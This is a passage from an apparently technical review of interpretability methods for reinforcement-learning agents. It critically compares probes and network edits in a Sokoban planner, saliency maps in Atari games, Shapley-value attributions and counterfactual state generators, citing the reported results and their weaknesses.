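Reading the neighbouring squares as well doubles the control's score but adds little to the network's, which supports the view that the network stores what will happen on a square in that square's own numbers. However, the control is easy to beat, because one raw square contains nothing about walls elsewhere, while the network has already combined information from across the board. The comparison shows that future moves can't be read off the raw square alone, but not that the network stores them as a plan.

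Drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded directions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes can grow at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a short corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they lead it a longer way round. When Bush and colleagues added a wall to block a route, the arrows changed to avoid it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows only sometimes changed. These are selected examples from hand-made levels.

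They also measured the plans over many levels and found that when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour better and better. In another test, a tempting first push would seal off a corridor with an unfinished box at its far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps with the shortest corridors (2 squares) and three with the longest (14 squares). This would make sense if the plan has to spread back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

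### Writing a different plan into the network

None of this proves that the network uses the information the probe reads. In the town where the battery is low exactly when it rains, a probe could detect rain perfectly in a robot whose network receives only the battery reading. Similarly, a probe for future moves might pick up other information that happens to predict them.

Bush and colleagues tested for use by editing the network while it played. Each probe has a list of 32 weights w for each answer. Adding these weights to a square's stored numbers g pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

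new g = g + w

They built 200 levels (25 designs, each rotated and reflected) in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box can take a short or a long route to its target. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They edited the network to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with a direction. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added the weights of random probes, scaled to a similar size.

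| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the stored plan changes the route in the predicted way, which is causal evidence that the probes alone could not provide. The control results for the agent's path are less reassuring than their averages suggest, because success rates vary so much between the five random probes (a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points) that at least one in each layer must have worked in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the squares along a path may sometimes be enough to keep the agent off it, regardless of what the edit represents. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random edits almost never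 worked.

Better evidence that the edits do more than disturb the network comes from 200 levels. Without extra time to think, the agent always fails these levels because its first push blocks a corridor. Writing a single step of the right plan into the network, such as the agent entering the corridor, let it solve levels without the extra time. Damage to the network would be unlikely to produce that result. But the effect depended on where the edit was made. In layer 2, writing in the push that moves the box aside worked no better than a random edit.

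### Easy to read, hard to steer with

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network and measured reading and steering separately. They used hard levels from a standard collection, tested edits at individual steps, and counted how often the agent's action changed accordingly.

| Concept | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked |
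|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% |

A probe can predict the agent's own moves fairly well, but changing the representation it reads hardly changes those moves. Someone who had only the probe's F1 scores would have been far too confident in citing that representation as a reason for the moves.

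Some edits failed because they would have pushed a box into a dead end, which the network tends to resist. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%, though allowing three attempts also makes the test easier. The rate for the agent's moves was still only 20.7%.

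This seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% for the agent's path in the 2025 study, but the experiments differ. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited whole stretches of a path, in simple levels with two clear alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and they suspect that contradictory information on other squares interfered. Their probe also reads the direction in which the agent leaves a square, not the direction from which it arrives. Another possible explanation is that the network plans mainly how the boxes will move and works out the agent's steps from that. Bush and colleagues suspect this too, because the decoded plans contain far fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent's movements.

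The two groups agree that the network contains a plan that influences its actions, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues describe a search in which the agent evaluates routes and rejects bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense, because they could not find a stored value for each competing plan. So there is good evidence for explanations such as "it pushed the box left as part of taking it around the wall", but weaker evidence for explanations such as "it considered the short route and rejected it because the corridor would be blocked".

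Taufeeque and colleagues also found actions that neither a plan for the boxes nor anything else on the board explains. The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same position. During these cycles, its decoded plan changes 60% faster than at other times, which suggests that the agent gains time to compute. When they trained a network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it replaced some of the walking with standing still, and the total number of steps spent in cycles stayed the same.

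### Choosing which concepts count

Bush and colleagues had thought of the two concepts before finding them in the network. Like the precondition search, a probe can only test concepts that somebody proposes. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate part of the choice by picking k concepts from a larger bank. Their method is for agents in which a predictor turns the state into yes-or-no answers about the chosen concepts, and the policy receives only those answers.

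States with identical answers look the same to such a policy, so a set of concepts is a state abstraction. Raman and colleagues want it to merge only states with nearly equal action values. They measure the distance between two states by the action whose value differs most:

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a

The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states that the concepts merge. For example, consider two states in which the delivery robot has a parcel, with γ at 0.9 as before.

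| State | "Parcel on board" | "Battery low" | Q(Deliver) | Q(Charge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | yes | yes | 3 | 9 |
| Full battery | yes | no | 10 | 9 |

If "parcel on board" is the only concept, the robot has to treat both states alike, although it should charge in one and deliver in the other. The error ε is 7, the difference between 10 and 3. Charging has the higher average value (9 against 6.5), but a robot that charges whenever it has a parcel never delivers anything and earns 0. The Q-values are calculated as if the robot will act optimally afterwards, which it can't do if it confuses the two states again at the next step. Adding the concept "battery low" separates the two states and reduces ε to 0.

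Raman and colleagues use a known result about state abstractions to limit the loss. If V* is the value of acting optimally and V_c the value of the best policy that uses only the chosen concepts, then in every state

V* − V_c ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

When ε is 0, nothing is lost. Otherwise the limit on the loss can be very loose. For the robot with one concept, the limit is 1,400, although the robot can't lose more than 10.

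Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), samples states from the agent's runs and chooses the concepts that minimise the total distance between merged states. It must also separate a fixed share ρ of the pairs of states in which the agent acts differently. Raman and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible ε if ρ is 0 and it separates pairs strictly in order of distance. In the experiments, they set ρ to 0.75 and relaxed the ordering rule, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

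That version nevertheless did well with a quarter of each bank's concepts. Raman and colleagues compared it with random selection and two simple rules on five tasks. When the predictors made no mistakes, it earned more reward than the best alternative in four tasks, by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with a locked door and 5% in the Atari game *Boxing*, but it did poorly in *Pong*. With predictors that made mistakes, it was best or nearly best in all four tasks tested. On a dataset of bird photographs, it picked the same 112 of 312 concepts that experts had chosen by hand, but so did a simple rule that prefers concepts whose answers vary most.

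As with "relevant" in APG Gen, a concept can count as "decision-relevant" because it affects the value of a state, even if it never changes what the agent does. The requirement to separate states with different actions only partly solves this, because the algorithm can still choose concepts that affect value alone.

The design guarantees that anything outside the chosen concepts can influence the policy's action only through the predictor's answers. But a quarter of the *Pong* bank is 57 concepts, and the policy passes them through a network with two layers of 256 units each. To find out which of the 57 answers mattered for a particular action, one still has to change them and see whether the action changes. Raman and colleagues edited answers in the running agents, but only to correct the predictors' mistakes, and they measured the effect on reward.

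## Saliency maps and the Breakout tunnel

An agent that plays a video game from the screen takes pixels as input rather than named concepts that a tester could edit, so researchers often explain its actions with saliency maps of the screen. One of the best-known claims to draw on these maps is that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel by hitting the same part of the wall repeatedly. A ball that gets through the tunnel bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and scores quickly.

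### From pixels to a map

The most direct method takes a gradient:

saliency of pixel i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

A gradient saliency map shows, for each pixel xᵢ, the rate at which an output f of the network changes when xᵢ changes slightly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found such maps hard to read. They attributed this to the changes that a gradient describes, which tend to produce images unlike any the game could show.

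Their own method blurs one small area of the frame and measures how far the output moves. If I is the frame and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

M is a mask with values close to 1 at the chosen point and close to 0 further away, so the rest of the frame stays sharp. The saliency of the point is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before turning them into probabilities. The formula adds up the squared differences between the two scores for each action and halves the total. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction. Their agents have an "actor", which scores the actions, and a "critic", which estimates the value V of the state, so the researchers draw a second map for the critic using ½(V(I) − V(I′))².

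Iyer and colleagues (2018) mask whole objects instead. Their program finds known shapes on the screen, such as an enemy, and paints over them in the background colour. The saliency of an object is the resulting fall in the Q-value of the chosen action â:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

### The tunnel lights up

The critic's saliency map showed little activity at first in a game of Breakout. The far left of the wall then became salient within 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70. Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next.

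They also tested their method on agents for which they knew what the maps should highlight. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move a strong expert agent would make, and trained networks to predict that move. Control networks received random hint pixels. The two kinds of network played similarly, but their maps clearly differed in all three games, with the hint pixels salient for the networks that could use them.

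The hint-pixel result is good evidence that the blur method can find an input that determines the action. It is weaker evidence for the claim about tunnels, because a hint pixel needs no interpretation, while a bright patch on the wall might reflect the tunnel, the left edge of the screen, or a part of the wall where the agent has usually scored. Saulières also classes the blur maps as explanations of single actions, and aiming at a tunnel is a strategy that takes many actions.

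### What researchers infer from maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps as evidence. They reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents and found 46 claims based on the maps, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers interpreted salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 (87%) they also inferred what it had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims came with any further experiment. In one of those, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path from its training, and the agent went past without eating it.

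Atrey and colleagues regard some of the claims as unfalsifiable. Their example comes from Seaquest, a submarine game, where researchers wrote that the agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. That seems too harsh, since someone could replace the diver with an enemy in the same place and check whether the agent acts the same way. But nobody had stated the claim in a form that called for such a test. Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

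{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, this means inferring from the salience of the bricks that the agent has learned to identify a partially complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball toward it.

A test of such a claim has to change the game and not just the picture. The game keeps a hidden state, with the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and draws the screen from it. Blurring a patch produces a screen that no state of the game would generate, so the network's reaction may be arbitrary. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

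| Change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | same | mirroring the wall |
| "Fat-hand" | changes | changes | changes by accident | moving the player somewhere else |

They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state a program can edit, and trained one agent for each of two games. In each of the three case studies, they compared saliency maps made using gradients, blurring and object masking.

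### Moving the bricks

If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should remain salient when the whole wall moves sideways. But saliency on the tunnel weakened when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and grew when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right in that frame, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and the pattern still did not carry over. They conclude that the saliency depends heavily on location, but they report no statistical test for this case.

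The original map may still have been correct. It shows how blurring each patch changed the output, and moving the wall afterwards doesn't alter those measurements. But the interpretation of the bright patch as "a tunnel" fails, because an equivalent tunnel elsewhere does not have the same effect.

Atrey and colleagues also assume, too strongly, that saliency must stay the same wherever the agent uses the same representation. The robot that charges if its battery is low or if an operator has recalled it follows the same rule whether or not it has been recalled, but the battery is salient only when it hasn't. Similarly, an agent that aims at every tunnel could have uneven saliency maps, for instance because the ball is sometimes already on course. The most direct test of the behaviour at the end of the template would be to move the tunnel, let the agent keep playing and count where the ball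 hits the wall. Atrey and colleagues report only saliency for Breakout, so they refute the inference from the map but don't establish whether the agent aims at tunnels.

### Changing the score

The other two case studies use Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may have used the score to track its position in a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

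The agent earned less, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. The saliency of the score hardly differed from normal. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. (According to the paper's text, only one of the four correlations is statistically significant, but its table lists p-values below 0.001 for three.) Even this weak correlation may be partly an artefact, because the analysis set saliency to zero after an agent died.

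Atrey and colleagues present this as a failure of saliency, since the maps looked similar even when the agent behaved very differently. But the experiment also confirms the most direct implication of the maps, that the agent depended on the score. The score was salient, and the agent played worse when it was altered. The maps could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would harm play the most.

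### Moving the enemies

Enemies close to the player seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies nearer or further away. They report that distance and saliency were not correlated in the recordings, and that moving the enemies had no effect on their saliency.

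That is roughly right for object masking. For the blur maps, their appendix reports that all five enemies were more salient in the recordings when they were closer. The correlations between distance and salience ranged from −0.19 to −0.32, each highly significant. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the other four, though this test used fewer frames. So the viewers had noticed a real pattern, but distance was probably not its main cause. This makes a stronger case for intervening than a complete lack of correlation would.

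Atrey and colleagues conclude from the three cases that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, useful for suggesting hypotheses that must then be tested by experiment. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes maps of agents as mainly exploratory so far, and tries to make them more systematic by measuring how they change during training.

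### Counting only the chosen action

Some of the trouble comes from the formulas. Suppose a blur raises the scores of all four of an agent's actions by 2. The blur formula gives a saliency of ½ × (4 × 2²) = 8, but the action probabilities do not change, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, noticed a similar problem in chess. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods mark her as salient even when she has no part in the tactic. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first turns the Q-values into shares:

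P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

Δp is the fall in this share when a feature disappears. If all Q-values fall by the same amount, Δp is 0. Puri and colleagues also want to exclude features that mainly affect other moves. They compute the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after the change, and measure how far the two sets of shares differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

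K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In an invented position, the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and two alternatives have 1 each.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Best move changes? | Fall in Q(s, â) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0, −1, −1 | no | 2 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | yes | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | yes | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA separates the queen from the knight, which the object-masking formula cannot do. In an example from Puri and colleagues, removing a black pawn would make another bishop move attractive, and they say the pawn should not be salient. But if removing the pawn makes the agent play a different move, the pawn helps explain why the agent chose this move rather than that one. SARFA is designed to lower the scores of such features, though in this example it lowers the pawn's score only from 0.50 to 0.46.

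To evaluate the maps, Puri and colleagues had three expert players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the experts' markings more closely than the earlier methods' maps did, and players also solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps. Both results concern what people find relevant in a position, and the chess program might have chosen the same move for other reasons.

### Randomising the network

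A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights one layer at a time, from the output backwards, and comparing the new maps with the original. Some methods produced much the same map after randomization, so their maps could not have been explaining the network's decisions.

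Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the check to five methods and four DQN agents, using 1,000 states from each game. Most of the methods passed. The exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the choice of action most directly. Blacking out the area instead of blurring it made no real difference. Scoring only the chosen action, rather than all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the weights. This measurement supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

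Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, so Huber and colleagues added an insertion test. They started from a completely obscured screen, uncovered the most salient pixels first, and recorded how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned (higher numbers are better). They obscured the screen with either black or random noise, and used randomly drawn maps as a baseline.

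| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA scored higher than the random maps in every game when the test used black, and lower in every game when it used noise. The SARFA maps in the table were made by blacking out parts of the screen. When Huber and colleagues made the maps by blurring instead, the scores on the noise test rose above those of the random maps in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and those on the black test fell to about the level of a random map. A salient patch therefore indicates how the agent reacts to one kind of damage, not that the patch matters in general. Their appendix also gives K as the divergence itself instead of 1/(1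 + D), which would favour features that disturb the other actions. If the code did the same, the test evaluated a different method from SARFA.

Newer results on the randomisation check are mixed and come from other kinds of network. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. In one type of network, disturbing the stop with the highest attribution changed the decision in 49% of steps, compared with 12% after randomising the weights. In another type, the figures were 47% and 27%. The paper counts both as passes. However, three gradient-based methods that scored almost equally well on changing decisions highlighted different groups of features, so a user could get different explanations from methods with similar scores.

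*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a clear failure of a randomisation check on an image classifier. After the researchers randomised the classifier's last three layers, some saliency maps from a method called SplitLRP still had a similarity of about 0.99 to the originals. The paper also cites criticism of the check and treats it as one diagnostic among several.

### Action, outcome or prediction

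Greydanus and colleagues saw the tunnel light up on the critic's map, which shows what affects the agent's forecast of reward. But the statement "It aims at the tunnel" is a claim about the agent's actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows how misleading it can be to confuse what affects the forecast with what affects the actions. Its framework, SVERL, measures a feature's influence with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding that feature over every order in which the features can be added. SILVER uses the same values.

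One of their examples is a small grid in which the best action is always to go north. An agent in the bottom row will earn 8 and one in the top row 9. If the agent's position is unknown, its expected reward is 8.5. Learning that it is in the bottom row lowers the forecast to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 even if it didn't know that coordinate, so knowing it changes neither its action nor its reward. The opposite happens in noughts and crosses, where a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws. Every square therefore has a Shapley value of 0 for the forecast, including the two that force the player to block.

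Beechey and colleagues therefore propose hiding features from the agent in one state, letting it act on what remains, and measuring the reward it then earns. For the hidden features, they average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features:

π_C(a | s) = E[π(a | S) | S agrees with s on the known features C]

A longer version of the framework, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), uses the example of a car at a junction to distinguish behaviour, outcomes and predictions. A road sign gives the direction and distance of the car's destination. The car turns right because the sign points right, so the direction explains its behaviour. The route to the left is equally short, so the direction doesn't affect the outcome. The distance helps an observer predict the rest of the trip,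 even if the car doesn't use it.

The averaging step has the same problem as the earlier example of the town where the delivery robot's battery is low exactly when it rains. In the state with a low battery, rain and a parcel, the Shapley values for charging depend on how one fills in the hidden facts. The first column fills them in from only the recorded states that match the known facts, while the second uses all recorded states.

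| Fact | Matching states only | Any recorded values |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Parcel on board | 0 | −0.04 |

The first method gives rain and battery equal credit, because in this town either one can be inferred from the other. The second runs the policy on combinations that never occur there, such as rain with a full battery, which shows that the battery matters far more. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the first method. They acknowledge that it can credit a feature the model never uses, but the second method relies on impossible inputs.

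Both columns add up to 0.5, the difference between charging for certain and charging half the time. Shapley values always add up in this way, so the sum is not evidence of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to have this property trivially pass a test of it. Beechey and colleagues write that any hypothesis about why a feature contributed must be tested, which is close to what Atrey and colleagues ask for.

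Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every possible subset of features, and the examples from 2023 are small games. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate Shapley values, with the aim of making the framework practical for larger tasks.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests a similar idea on robots whose networks turn images and a written instruction into movements. It ranks parts of the input by their effect on the whole task, then replaces the top-ranked parts and runs the task again from the same start. Its ranking scored 0.81 for the resulting loss of success, against 0.67 for a ranking by immediate change in the action and 0.28 for a random one. Keeping only the top-ranked parts recovered little of the robot's success under any method (0.10 at best). The paper concludes that its ranking is more faithful than the one based on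 immediate change, but the test counts completed tasks, which favours a method designed to predict them. The immediate change in the action may be the better measure for explaining why the robot closed its gripper at a particular moment.

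## Counterfactual game states in Atari

A saliency map can show that an agent's output depends on a patch of the screen, but not what would have to be there for the agent to act differently. A counterfactual state shows this with a second, altered picture. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent controls a ship at the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. In the original picture, the agent moves left and shoots. In the altered picture, an alien is missing and the agent moves right, so a viewer will conclude that the alien mattered to the agent's choice.

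*STACHE* (2025) gives an exact definition. For a state s₀, a minimal counterfactual state is

s* = the state s′ closest to s₀ for which π(s′) ≠ π(s₀)

*STACHE* pairs the minimal counterfactual with a robustness region, the set of states around s₀ in which the action stays the same. For the delivery robot, the minimal counterfactual was a full battery. If states that differ in one fact count as neighbours, the region contains all five states in which the robot charges.

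A program can check eight states one by one, but not every possible screen. Researchers therefore search for counterfactual states or generate them, usually with three requirements. The agent must choose another action in the altered state (validity). The change must be small, either in total size (proximity) or in the number of features it touches (sparsity). And the state must be realistic. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) explain that a high probability of the new action isn't enough, because an agent can assign that action a high probability in images that people immediately recognise as fake, or change its action because of edits too small to see. When they tried an existing method for image classifiers, it produced images that were either identical to the original or full of "snow".

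The counterfactuals above all change the state. The "what if" questions in the extended version of CAPS change the action instead. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) changes whole sequences of actions to find a better outcome.

### Redrawing the screen

Olson and colleagues divide the trained agent into two parts. The first, A, turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, z. The last layer, π, turns z into a probability for each action. They leave both parts unchanged and train other networks around them:

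1. An encoder E compresses a frame into 16 numbers. A generator G redraws the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
2. G could ignore the probabilities if the 16 numbers contained everything. To prevent this, a discriminator tries to guess the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to keep it as uncertain as possible. G then has to get whatever is related to the action from the probabilities.
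3. A second encoder and decoder, E_w and D_w, compress z into 128 numbers, w, and turn them back into z. Their training arranges the values of w so that a small step usually leads to another internal state the agent might really have.

To explain a frame s, the program starts from w₀ = E_w(A(s)) and adjusts w by gradient descent to minimise

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(w), a′))

The first term keeps w close to its starting point, and the second falls as the new action a′ becomes more likely. The program turns the resulting w into action probabilities, and G generates the counterfactual frame from these probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

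So the search changes the agent's internal numbers, and the picture is made afterwards. The procedure never feeds the picture back to the agent to see how the agent acts. A "small" change also means a small change in the internal numbers, not in the pixels.

Some of the pictures are easy to interpret. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes, the agent would have gone up and left if the cube to its upper right had already changed colour. Others show impossible game states, such as a Seaquest picture with two submarines, although the player only ever has one. Saulières reproduces a picture from this method in which Ms. Pac-Man has disappeared.

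### An agent that could not see its ship

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people to rate frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost one point, that result is weak evidence that they look alike.

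Their main study used two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which couldn't see its own ship because the researchers had masked that part of the screen. Sixty participants who weren't experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and tried to say which one was faulty and what it couldn't see. They then looked at ten explanations per agent, ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own ticks, and answered again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals as explanations, and the other half saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently. Each real frame was the most similar one, by the agent's internal numbers, among 25 million recorded frames.

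| Explanations | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Exact fault, before | Exact fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

The real frames were perfectly realistic but often very different from the frame they were supposed to explain, with many aliens added or removed. (The paper also states that both kinds of explanation made people significantly better at identifying the faulty agent. For the real frames, its own counts fell from 19 people to 14.)

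The generated frames were clearly useful here, though the chart may also have helped, and several participants said it did. Olson and colleagues used a stronger training setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its pictures more visible, so the two agents' pictures may have differed for reasons unrelated to the fault.

Participants could also do the task without valid counterfactuals. In every picture generated for the faulty agent, the ship stayed where it was, so they only had to notice which object never moved. The ship probably stays in place because the agent can't see it, so the agent's action probabilities contain little information about its position, and G has to take the position from the 16 numbers, which stay the same. The pictures can therefore reveal an input that the agent ignores, even if the agent would not act differently when shown them.

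### Translating frames from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) checked this by showing the pictures to the agents. The pictures from Olson and colleagues' method produced the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. The agents had five or six actions, so choosing one at random would have matched the intended action about as often.

Their own method treats the problem as image translation, the technique that turns photos of horses into photos of zebras and leaves the background alone. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose in them. "Frames where it goes left" and "frames where it goes right" then play the part of horses and zebras. An existing network for translating between several kinds of image, StarGAN, learns from three pressures:

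- A discriminator tries to tell generated frames from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures.
- The discriminator also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, and the generator has to produce frames for which it predicts the new action.
- Translating a frame to the new action and back again has to restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The method needs only frames and actions, not access to the agent's network. But the generator then learns to make pictures that work on an imitation of the agent rather than on the agent itself, which may explain why many of them still fail.

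Huber and colleagues tested three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and the two Space Invaders agents from the 2021 study. Sparsity here is the share of pixel values that stay the same, so higher is better.

| Agent | Validity, new method | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Sparsity, new method | Sparsity, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, rewarded most for blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
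| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, faulty | 53% | 17% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Cleaning the training data, which included removing duplicate frames and balancing the actions, raised validity for the first agent from 45% to 59%. The new method was also faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per picture. The older one took between 0.02 and 6 seconds on average, depending on the agent.

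Proximity is 1 minus the average change per pixel value, expressed as a fraction of the largest possible change. Every method scored between 0.992 and 0.998 for every agent, so the measure is not very informative. Removing an object that covers 0.5% of the screen would lower the score by at most 0.005, even if that object were the only ghost nearby.

The validity figures are also uncertain because the agent saw a frozen game. These agents receive the last four frames, which lets them detect movement, but the generator produces only one, so Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of it. Some actions may have changed, or failed to change, because nothing moved. Giving the agent four copies of the unedited frame would show how often freezing alone changes its action.

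In the user study, people saw five frames from each Pac-Man agent, along with its actions, and had to name the object that mattered most to its strategy. With one point available per agent, the average score was 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one, a significant improvement over both. Neither kind of counterfactual helped people choose which agent would earn more points or survive longer. People who saw the older method's pictures were significantly less satisfied than those who saw no counterfactuals, and the new method did not raise satisfaction. Some people complained about flaws in the pictures.

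The comparison slightly favours the counterfactuals. Each group started with 30 people. All 30 remained in the group without counterfactuals, and 23 remained in the group with the new method. People were excluded partly for never looking at the counterfactuals. This could only happen in groups that had them, so those groups may have ended up with more attentive members.

### Close in pixels, far away in moves

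A realistic picture can still show something that couldn't have happened from where the game stood. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, give the example of a Breakout screen without the ball. It differs from the original by a few pixels, but no sequence of moves removes the ball from the game. They propose measuring distance by the actions needed to get from the state x to the altered state. For a sequence of actions A, they define

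reachability: R = the number of actions in A

cost-efficiency: C = the total reward collected along the way

stochastic certainty: S = the probability that, after A, the agent chooses the desired action a′

S matters because chance can spoil a plan. The program estimates it by running the sequence many times and counting how often the agent ends up choosing a′. It then looks for the sequence with the lowest

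L = αR + βC + γ(1 − S)

where α, β and γ set the importance of each part. (C is a reward, so β has to be negative if cheaper routes are to win.) To find the sequence, the program grows a tree of possible futures from x, extends the branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and keeps only states in which the agent really chooses a′.

An invented example, similar to one of their test games, shows how the two kinds of distance can conflict. On a 3 × 3 grid, the agent stands in the top left corner and a dragon in the top right, with a tree between them. The agent shoots whenever it shares a row or column with the dragon and nothing is in the way. Felling the tree takes five strokes, and there is a 20% chance that it grows back before the agent can shoot. Every action costs 1. In the table, feature distance is the sum of the changes in the agent's row, its column and the presence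 of the tree (0 or 1).

| State in which the agent shoots | Feature distance | R | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree is gone | 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.8 |
| The agent is one square below the dragon | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
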